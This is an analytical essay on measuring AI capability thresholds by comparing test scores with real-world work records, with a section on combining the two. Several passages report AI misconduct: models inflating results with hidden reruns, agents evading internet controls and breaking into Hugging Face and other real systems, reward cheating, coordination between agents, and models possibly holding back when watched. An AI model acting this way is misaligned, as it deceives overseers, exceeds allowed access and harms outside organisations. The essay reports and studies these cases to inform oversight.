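In a harder, open-ended task, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours on the specialized chips used for such work, but no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique.

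On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance makes scores vary along a bell curve, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. The models' reasoning shows that they knew reruns would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model) and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. A person therefore had to check everything, and the score doesn't reflect that help.

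The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had difficulty carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

This is a single invention, and another might have suited the models better, but other trials had similar results. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a Princeton project called CRUX in which agents wrote research papers, which the researchers behind the original human work graded and rejected. In research trials run by the AI company Prime Intellect, no model produced a fundamentally new method, although some chose and interpreted their experiments much better than others. These trials don't show that AI can't invent things,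 since OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs, in the same month as Epoch's test. But noisy training experiments are harder to verify than formal proofs, which a computer can check, because they depend on honest reporting.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real research tasks that its staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share finished without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between August 1 and October 18 the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing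 the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI explained its scoring in an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI classifier examined the agents' sessions, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The scoring covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could find, and the published rates excluded any that remained uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so these details may have changed.

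Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes can make the measured success rate very inaccurate. If 40 of every 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 46% of the other 60, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%. It would be closer to 28% if people tend to abandon failed sessions without comment, and closer to 68% if they tend to leave once they have a good result.

The bigger problem is that researchers choose what to delegate. They presumably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, so 46% is not the share of all two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents could do. This choice also affects the trend. For example, staff might delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, with agents always succeeding at the October rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. If monitoring grew from 20% to 39% of the tasks, the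 overall rate would rise from 36% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI accepts that its staff may have changed what they assign.

The success rate could also hide progress, because people hand over harder and vaguer work as they come to trust agents, which lowers the rate even while the agents improve. The September report found that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Better agents probably explain a good part of the doubling from 23% to 46%, given its size, but the figures can't show how much. A random sample of all the research tasks at the company, including those people did themselves, would give a better estimate.

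In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Counting every success would therefore have given at least twice the figure for unaided success. Like a Vineland score, the unaided rate doesn't distinguish an agent that needed one hint from one that needed twenty.

OpenAI also publishes measures of activity, which are easier to collect but less informative. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day. But Grendel1209 pointed out on the forum LessWrong that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off (*Grendel1209's Shortform*, 2026). Limited computing power might explain this, since agents can write code faster than a company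 can buy chips. The staff OpenAI interviewed valued the agents but criticized their research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

Anthropic instead measures the share of all its research and development work, including work people did themselves, that Claude "led". The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Because the total includes people's own work, picking easy tasks for Claude doesn't inflate the figure as it could inflate OpenAI's. However, leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, which is a looser standard than finishing it alone, and Claude produced some of the ratings. People at both companies still choose what to study. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute notes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

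### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses logs to measure how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works before it stops or someone stops it. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that part of it came from people trusting the agent more or giving it bigger jobs.

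Experienced users let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. New users usually approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. A low number of interruptions could therefore mean that an agent needs little help or that its user is checking each step.

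Working for longer also doesn't guarantee success, since an agent can spend 45 minutes going in the wrong direction. A more useful result is that between August and December 2025, success on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled while interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. Together, these changes are decent evidence that the agent was doing more with less help, though either alone would be ambiguous. The staff had also had four more months to learn how to use it.

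### Passing the tests and being accepted

Software offers the best chance to compare benchmark scores directly with real work, because many coding benchmarks use real problems from public projects and count a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. Researchers can then ask the projects' maintainers whether they would accept the code.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had maintainers review 296 solutions that AI agents had written for SWE-bench, a popular benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* attributes the rejections to code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions. To account for the maintainers' strictness, METR also had them review human solutions that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of those,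 and METR's estimate of one half already adjusts for this. The study measures the agents' first drafts, whereas human contributors can normally revise their code after a review.

An earlier METR study estimated how much work remains after AI-written code passes its tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects and passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its solutions was ready to use. Fixing a solution that had passed would have taken a person about 26 minutes on average, roughly a third of the time needed to do the whole task. These solutions would still save time, but much less than passing the tests suggests.

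METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI saves time overall (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterward believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. They misjudged the direction of the effect even after working with the tool, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on informants.

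The February 2026 follow-up suggests that newer tools had reversed the result. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. But many developers had become unwilling to work without AI and held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true saving was likely larger. Selection probably has the opposite effect on OpenAI's success rate, making it look higher than it is.

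Newer models have clearly become more useful in real work, but their scores have risen too, so it is less clear that the gap between their scores and their work has narrowed. The maintainers reviewed code from 2024 and 2025, so their verdict may not hold for the models of late 2026. Astra has come close to the maximum score on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks but earned only 65% of the points on Epoch's office tasks, though the two scores are on different scales.

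### Which measures record independence and duration

| Measure | Who judges | Human help | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts, without knowing the author | None after the instructions | One product | 83% wins or ties, March 2026 |
| METR time horizons | Software and reviewers | None | One task, in human hours | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6; unreliable above 16 |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | None after the brief | One project | 2.5%, October 2025 |
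| Project Vend | The shop's accounts | Physical work, tools and some advice | Weeks to months | A loss, then mostly profit, 2025 |
| Epoch's training-method test | Epoch's researchers | None | One research project | 15% of the human gain for the better model, October 2026 |
| OpenAI's delegated tasks | An AI classifier | Intervention rules out success | Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 46%, October 2026 |
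| Claude Code logs | No one, in most sessions | Interruptions counted | Single stretches of work | Longest stretches over 45 minutes, January 2026 |

GDPval, the time horizons and the Remote Labor Index only resemble work. They show what an agent can produce alone, but only because the evaluators forbid help. Each task starts fresh, so an agent that remembered nothing from one task to the next could do well on all three. Epoch's training-method test lasts longer and leaves more decisions to the agent, but it is still a staged project.

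Project Vend is the only one of these sources in which the agent's earlier decisions affected its work for weeks, as when it ran short of money after selling metal cubes at a loss. But it covers a single shop, whose customers worked for the developer and enjoyed teasing the agent. The records from OpenAI and Anthropic cover far more work and count human interventions, which makes them the best evidence on independence. They are weaker evidence on whether an agent can sustain work over time, because they count each task separately. An agent that monitors a training run on Tuesday and fixes a bug on Wednesday has two successes in such a record, even if an employee had to explain the whole project again in between.

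To record sustained performance, evaluators would follow one agent in one job for several months and log each correction and how many minutes it took. Companies already keep most of this information about human contractors in timesheets and review comments.

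## What a trigger based on real-world performance would miss

Following one agent in one job for several months would show how well it sustains ordinary work. But a model can do serious harm on its first day of use, or be dangerous in a field where nobody has deployed it, and records of its work in that job would not reveal either risk.

### Harm on the first day of use

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, largely because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave access to a group of launch partners and over 40 other organizations to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that widespread use by its staff began on February 24, so the company had six weeks of everyday experience with the model by the announcement. In tests, the model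 had also found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, worked out how to exploit them, and completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

A trigger that needed three months of public use would have left the model open to everyone until July. How much that matters depends on how far ahead of other models it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If other models kept to that trend,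 they would match it in about November. A rule that required six months of observation from the announcement would have produced a finding in October, leaving defenders only about a month to prepare before other models caught up.

The real-world evidence was also harder to interpret than the benchmarks. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent that much on looking. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that there was a clear advance in exploiting flaws but not in finding them.

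A defender of performance-based triggers could reply that real-world evidence doesn't have to take months, since Anthropic tried the model on real software and got results in time. This is a good reply, but it drops the requirement that performance be sustained, because those trials measured the model's best efforts over a short period. The case also doesn't show that test-based thresholds work. Anthropic notes that its formal safety policy did not require the restriction, so the decision came from the company's judgment, not a trigger.

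### Models that the public never uses

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the matter. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. In one result that is already public, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Anyone judging Anthropic's progress by its customers' work records would have missed that model.

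Some laws have the same gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that if duties begin when a company deploys a system or places it on the market, it may be unclear whether they cover a system that only the company's staff use. Outsiders also have much less evidence about an internal model, because it has no history of public use like the one METR relied on to judge Claude Opus 4.6.

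Companies could record internal use instead. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, so the evidence accumulates anyway. OpenAI already tracks how much its staff use agents, what that costs compared with staff pay, and how researchers divide their time. But outsiders have no right to see such records in a standard form. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes one type of report that would satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest disclosing a model's capabilities, how staff use it, the safety measures around it, and who makes decisions about it.

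Internal records would contain a lot about programming but little about nursing or law, because the users are mostly AI researchers and engineers. First impressions can also be wrong. In the early weeks with Mythos Preview, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledges that it followed up mainly on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

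Internal use is also a risk. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Before giving Mythos Preview to its staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. A trigger based on records of internal use could not have informed the decision to give staff access, because there were no records yet.

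### Dangerous in one field

Mythos Preview impressed security experts, but Anthropic's staff found it disappointing as a colleague when surveyed. Under a trigger based on general office work, it would have ranked below a junior researcher, even though it could break into a small company's network.

Averages make this problem worse. Suppose a trigger covers 44 occupations, as OpenAI's GDPval does, and requires an average success rate of 50%. A model succeeds at 40% of the work in every occupation. Its successor is no better in 43 of them but reaches 95% in computer security. The average rises by only 1.25 points (55 ÷ 44) to 41.25%, well short of the threshold.

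Gary Marcus doubts that Mythos is AGI, but he writes in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm!" A rule that tied every safeguard to a finding of AGI would therefore take effect too late for some dangers, whether it used tests or work records.

The obvious fix is to measure each dangerous field separately. Real-world evidence could work quite well for hacking, because companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, which takes much the same skills as a criminal attack. Epoch AI quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks, which estimated that AI models had done a year's worth of this work in under three weeks. But there is no lawful job making biological weapons, so evaluators have to assess that danger through tests of related knowledge and skills.

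### Competent work and bad conduct

AISI distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when given the opportunity, and considers the second a much harder scientific problem. Work records mostly show what a model can do. In 2026, several companies disclosed incidents in which capable models behaved badly.

The most serious incident began with a set of security exercises at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI used the model mainly responsible only internally. Much of the activity came from attempts to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed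 with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer to their exercise but carried on because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had found it.

This kind of conduct can look like good work to anyone who sees only the results. In another exercise that OpenAI describes, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software. It found a way to copy the original instead, submitted the copy and received a high reward.

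Anthropic found four incidents of its own. In each, a model had been told that its security exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models broke into real systems. Anthropic blames their habits of discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and of continuing a task even when that could cause harm. The runs involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and an employer would normally be pleased with an agent that kept working on a hard problem for so long.

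AISI had a similar experience when it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

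Anthropic thinks the conduct in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If so, monitoring ordinary work is a poor way to detect it. If a model does something seriously harmful in one session out of 10,000, the chance that 1,000 sessions contain no example is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A spotless three-month record would be weak evidence of good conduct in unusual situations.

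Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests also gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It has since simulated one of the incidents. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated beforehand, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

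Work records can include conduct. The Vineland pilot's items on work cover safety and cooperation, and an employer who logs an agent's corrections can also log its violations. Full records of what a model did are especially useful because people can search them later, but a search can miss relevant records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. Only in August did it find a fourth, from January, in records that the first search had missed. At OpenAI, a team noticed some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what those signs meant.

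Interpreting the records is difficult too. In July, Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later withdrew this explanation because it had relied too much on the models' own written reasoning. Clinicians are similarly wary of relying on self-reports from the people they assess.

### Capable systems that people don't use

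A system can also do little real work because people don't use it. In OpenAI's figures on its own workforce, the lawyers, finance staff and recruiters moved most of their AI use to the company's agent, Codex, only around April 2026, after other departments. They then switched quickly, and by the time of the report more than 85% of the text that AI produced for the average lawyer or recruiter came from Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 13-fold in the legal department and 56-fold in research. Somebody who studied the legal department in March would have found few examples of agents doing legal work, and could easily have put this down to the agents' ability. (These figures measure how much text the AI produced, so they don't show whether any of it was good.)

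If this happens inside the company that makes the product, delays elsewhere are probably longer. OpenAI's *终结能力悬置* (2026), a report on ending the "capability overhang", argues that AI is improving faster than people are putting it to use. OpenAI profits from faster adoption, but the claim is still plausible.

Price can have the same effect. Mythos Preview cost its outside users $125 per million output tokens. A job that takes two million tokens would cost $250, so an employer who can hire a person to do it for $200 will do that. If the price falls by half, the same employer will choose the model. The system's record would then suddenly improve even though the system hadn't changed. Laws can also keep a system out of a job altogether, for instance where only a licensed professional may sign off on the work.

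Whether this is an error depends on the trigger's purpose. For a payment clause, low use may be what the parties want to measure. Morris and colleagues would object, since they define AGI by "potential, not deployment". For a safety rule, low use is misleading because the barriers mostly affect law-abiding users. A criminal doesn't need a license and may be willing to pay $250 for an attack that could bring in thousands.

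An assessor can reduce the error by counting successes per attempt instead of total work done. Slow adoption then makes the estimate less precise without making the system look worse. If nobody has tried the system in a job, the right entry is "no evidence", whereas it would score 0 on the Vineland. But success per attempt still depends on which tasks people choose to hand over, as it does in OpenAI's research figures.

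### Records held by a company with a stake in the answer

OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding of AGI under its contract with Microsoft, while a developer facing expensive safeguards would gain from a late one. Either company could influence a work record without falsifying anything. Suppose an agent could finish 60% of its tasks without help, and the trigger is set at 50%. Managers might, perhaps with good reason, tell staff to step in whenever they feel unsure. If staff then interrupt a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, the recorded rate of unaided success is 45%, which is below the trigger.

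An early finding can bring publicity as well as money. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" on schedule. OpenAI had set the goal and the deadline and judged the result itself. There is no sign that it judged dishonestly, but no outsider had agreed beforehand on what would count as meeting the goal.

Restricting a model can also look self-serving. A skeptic quoted by Marcus thought the Mythos announcement "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Others took Anthropic at its word, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The evidence has since favored Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to exploit flaws, but Epoch AI didn't finish assembling that evidence until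 June.

Developers can influence test scores as well, but an outsider with access to the model can rerun a test in a few days. Nobody can rerun an agent's last three months at work, so the closest substitute is to let outsiders read the full records. After its four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to records of its models' behavior, including from before and after the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides can extend it. Anthropic did this voluntarily, however, and a company with something to hide could refuse.

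### Deficits in people, dangers in machines

Some problems with the comparison would remain even if the records were complete and honest. Clinicians use scales to identify what a person can't do, so that other people will provide support and protection, whereas AI thresholds are meant to identify unusual ability, usually to protect everyone else.

The Vineland doesn't count success that depended on help, which is sensible when the aim is to find out who needs help. For a dangerous ability, one success with help may be enough to cause harm, so assessors should score it differently. A model might succeed at a harmful task in only one attempt out of 50, and only when an expert gives it hints. Under the Vineland's rules, it would score 0 for that task. But if the attempts are independent, an expert who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

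Clinicians also compare a child with other children of the same age, but AI systems have no equivalent group. If assessors compared a system with other models, the comparison would keep changing as new models appeared, and the system could go from exceptional to average within a year while remaining just as dangerous. Assessors can compare a system with skilled people instead, and many already do, but this only works for tasks that people also do.

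A person assessed in March is still the same person in September, but in those six months a company may replace its AI agent's model, give the agent new tools or rewrite its instructions. The shop agent in Project Vend went from losing money to mostly making it after changes of all these kinds, so it is debatable whether the two phases assessed the same system. Models with the same name can also differ. Epoch AI found that two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation, an early one close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and a later one that was much better, so people who disagreed about "Mythos" were sometimes discussing different models.

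If a rule required six months of observation for every new version, and the company updated the model every two months, no version would complete its record. If the rule let records carry over between versions, someone would have to decide how large a change counts as a new system.

Developers can also run many copies of a system at once. During the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another, shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI believes this made them far more capable than any one agent alone, so even careful observation of a single agent would have underestimated them. Clinical scales offer no guidance on this because people can't be copied.

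Finally, the comparison is between two ways of measuring, and it does not describe AI systems as disabled or disabled people as machines. It calls for care because mental age compared adults with children, and the names of its grades became insults. The philosophers Eva Kittay and Licia Carlson have also criticized colleagues who compare people with severe intellectual disability to animals in arguments about moral status, partly because such arguments use disabled people to make a point about something else. Using the history of diagnosing intellectual disability to improve AI contracts carries some of the same risk, particularly if writers never ask whether the diagnosis helped the people who received it.

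## Combining tests and observed performance in one threshold

Like the diagnosis of intellectual disability, a rule about AI systems could have two requirements, taking effect only when a system has both a high test score and a strong record at work. It could instead take effect when a system has either one. These two rules can give very different results, even when they use the same measures.

### "Both" and "either"

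Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous AI systems and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that records of how systems perform at work catch only 60% of the dangerous ones, because some do harm before many records exist, but wrongly flag just 5% of the safe ones. To measure the real rates, researchers would need a set of systems that they already knew to be dangerous or safe.

If the errors are independent, a mistake by one measure is no guide to whether the other will make one, and the rates multiply:

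- A "both" rule catches 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of safe ones.
- An "either" rule misses a dangerous system only if both measures miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time, so it catches 96%. It clears a safe system only if both measures do, which happens 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of the time, so it wrongly flags 24%.

Among 100 systems of which 10 are dangerous, the averages would be:

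| Rule | Dangerous systems caught (of 10) | Safe systems flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Records alone | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Both | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| Either | 9.6 | 21.6 |

The best rule depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to burden a safe one. In this example, "both" is best if a miss is less than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm, the test alone is best if it is between 4.75 and 6 times as bad, and "either" is best if it is more than 6 times as bad.

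Those figures depend heavily on how common dangerous systems are. If only 1 system in 100 is dangerous, they rise to about 52 and 66, because there are many more safe systems to flag by mistake. Someone who thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer "either" when 10% of systems are dangerous but "both" when 1% are. For a model that could help kill thousands of people, a miss is probably far more than 66 times as bad as some unnecessary security work, so "either" still looks right, though it may not be for milder dangers.

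### Why a payment clause may choose differently

When a payment clause gives the wrong result, one company gains what the other loses, so neither kind of error is obviously worse. An "either" rule takes effect when the first of the two measures reaches its threshold, and a "both" rule takes effect only when the second does. That delay matters less for payments than for safeguards, because a payer can make up for a late start with interest, but nobody can apply a safeguard retroactively.

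The parties also have different reasons to distort the measures. A developer that wants to avoid safeguards might test its models badly. If the test then catches only 50% of dangerous systems, requiring both measures catches 30% instead of 54%, while accepting either still catches 80%. A safety rule is therefore harder to cheat if it accepts either measure. A company that wants to collect a payment might instead inflate its test scores. If the test then wrongly flags 60% of systems, accepting either measure wrongly flags 62% of them, while requiring both wrongly flags only 3%, so a payment clause is harder to cheat if it requires both.

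Anthropic's threshold for automated research can already be met by either of two routes, but the company judges both itself, which removes much of the protection against cheating.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes another rule, in which doctors give a second test only to patients whose first result is unclear. For AI, a clear test result could establish within days whether a system meets the threshold, and only borderline systems would need months of observation. This would save a lot of work, but observation couldn't correct a test result that was clear but wrong.

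### When the same systems fool both measures

The calculations above assume independent errors, which is optimistic. A model that recognizes when people are watching might hold back both on a test and in monitored work. In the extreme case, the records miss every dangerous system that the test misses. The "either" rule then catches 90% of dangerous systems, the same as the test alone, and the records add only false alarms.

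At the opposite extreme, the two measures never miss the same dangerous system, so "either" catches all dangerous systems and "both" catches only 50%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives general limits of this kind for medical tests. Applied here, they mean that, however the errors are related, "both" catches 50% to 60% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags at most 5% of safe ones, while "either" catches 90% to 100% and wrongly flags 20% to 25%.

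An "either" rule at its worst therefore catches far more dangerous systems than a "both" rule at its best. But a second measure adds more to an "either" rule if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. A private test by an outside group and work records from several customers would probably share fewer weaknesses than two tests that the developer designed and ran.

### What a performance clause has to specify

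Someone has to write the rules for observed work, whereas a test comes with most of its rules. The examples below are for a hypothetical agent that handles insurance claims.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Kinds of work | Household claims under $20,000, which the assessor draws at random |
| Period | 200 claims over 90 days |
| Permitted support | The insurer's usual software and written procedures, but no corrections by staff |
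| Comparison workers | Claims handlers with at least two years' experience |
| Pass mark | 80% of claims completed to the insurer's normal standard |
| Treatment of error | A 95% range, and a rule for when it includes the pass mark |
| Assessor | A firm that both sides choose, with the same fee whatever it finds |
| Access to records | Full logs, including abandoned claims |
| Change of model | A new model starts again, but a security fix does not |

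The random draw keeps staff from handing over only the easy claims. The comparison workers' results show whether the pass mark is reasonable. If experienced handlers complete 76% of such claims to the same standard, a pass mark of 80% requires the agent to outperform them.

### An agent that completes 150 of 200 claims

Suppose the agent completes 150 of the 200 claims, or 75%. The standard error of that rate is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 3.1 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from about 69% to 81%. It includes the pass mark of 80%, much as the range around a prisoner's IQ score can include 70. The outcome depends on what the clause says about error:

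- If only the observed rate counts, the agent falls short.
- If someone has to show that the true rate is at least 80%, the agent also falls short. It would have needed 170 successes.
- If the rule applies unless the developer can rule out a rate of 80%, the rule takes effect. The developer could have ruled it out only with 147 successes or fewer.

Any result from 148 to 169 leaves it uncertain whether the threshold has been met. A payment clause would probably put the burden of proof on whoever is claiming the money. With a safety rule, there is more reason to act on doubt, as Anthropic did when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help with weapons.

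The easiest way to get more evidence is to look at the individual claims. Suppose 12 of the 50 failures happened because nobody gave the agent the right files. Without those claims, it completed 150 of 188, or 79.8%, almost exactly the pass mark. Or suppose staff corrected the agent's work on 10 of its 150 successes. If those count as failures, the rate falls to 70% and the top of the range to 76%, which is below the pass mark. The clause should set rules in advance for how to count both kinds of claim.

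The assessor should also check how similar the claims are. The range assumes 200 independent claims, but a flood can produce ten nearly identical ones, and an agent that misunderstands one may get all ten wrong. If the claims come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 claims give about as much information as 105 independent ones. The range then widens to between 67% and 83%.

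The next step is to observe more work, and more is needed the closer the agent is to the pass mark. If it keeps completing 75% of claims, the range will exclude 80% after about 290 claims in total, or roughly 40 more days. If its rate settles at 78%, that will take about 1,650 claims and two years. The clause therefore needs a maximum extension and a default outcome if the result is still unclear. It should also fix the length of any extension in advance, because a party that can stop at any time may stop when the results happen to favor it.

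### Where a pass mark comes from

The most principled basis for a safety rule's pass mark is the amount of risk that society will accept. The two sides of a contract can bargain over whether the mark is 75% or 80%, but a safety rule needs a better reason for its number.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might limit how much an AI system can raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

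Suppose a government will accept at most an extra 1-in-1,000 chance per year that AI helps someone carry out a particular kind of attack. If ten groups try each year, the AI can raise each group's chance of success by at most about 1 in 10,000. Evaluators would then set the capability threshold at the level of AI ability that gives a group that much help.

Each step of this calculation is uncertain. If the number of groups could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the limit for each group could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Direct measurement is also impractical at these odds. After 300 trials without a success, evaluators can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 1%, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such trials.

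Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. This seems right, because even a rough risk estimate makes the drafters explain why they chose one level of ability over another.

Other industries do use exact risk figures. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. An OECD summary of discussions at the AI Action Summit, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cites this figure but warns against the analogy with AI. Aircraft makers know from long experience how often parts fail, but AI developers have nothing comparable for most catastrophic risks.

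### Warning levels below the threshold

If a company gets no warning before a model crosses the threshold, it may not have safeguards ready. Google DeepMind sets its alert levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. How far below the threshold an alert should be set depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the threshold is the ability to do 40-hour tasks, and the length of tasks models can do doubles every six months. If the company tests every three months and needs another three to prepare safeguards, the alert should go off at 20 hours. If the doubling time falls to four months, it should go off at about 14.

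Google DeepMind says it may adjust its alerts or test more often if progress makes the buffer too small. It may also move an alert after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Moving an alert is reasonable when it was too cautious, but an outsider should have to approve the change because it lets the company dismiss its own warning.

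Buffers are hard to get right in practice. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer in its policy, and that it had relied partly on rough predictions. In its current policy, Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding safeguards.

Warning levels also reduce the need to choose between requiring both kinds of evidence and accepting either one. A high test score or a strong work record could be enough to start closer monitoring and simple precautions, while the most burdensome measures could wait for stronger evidence. But for a danger that could do all its harm at once, it would still be a mistake to wait for both a high score and a strong record.

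### Outside assessors and incident reports

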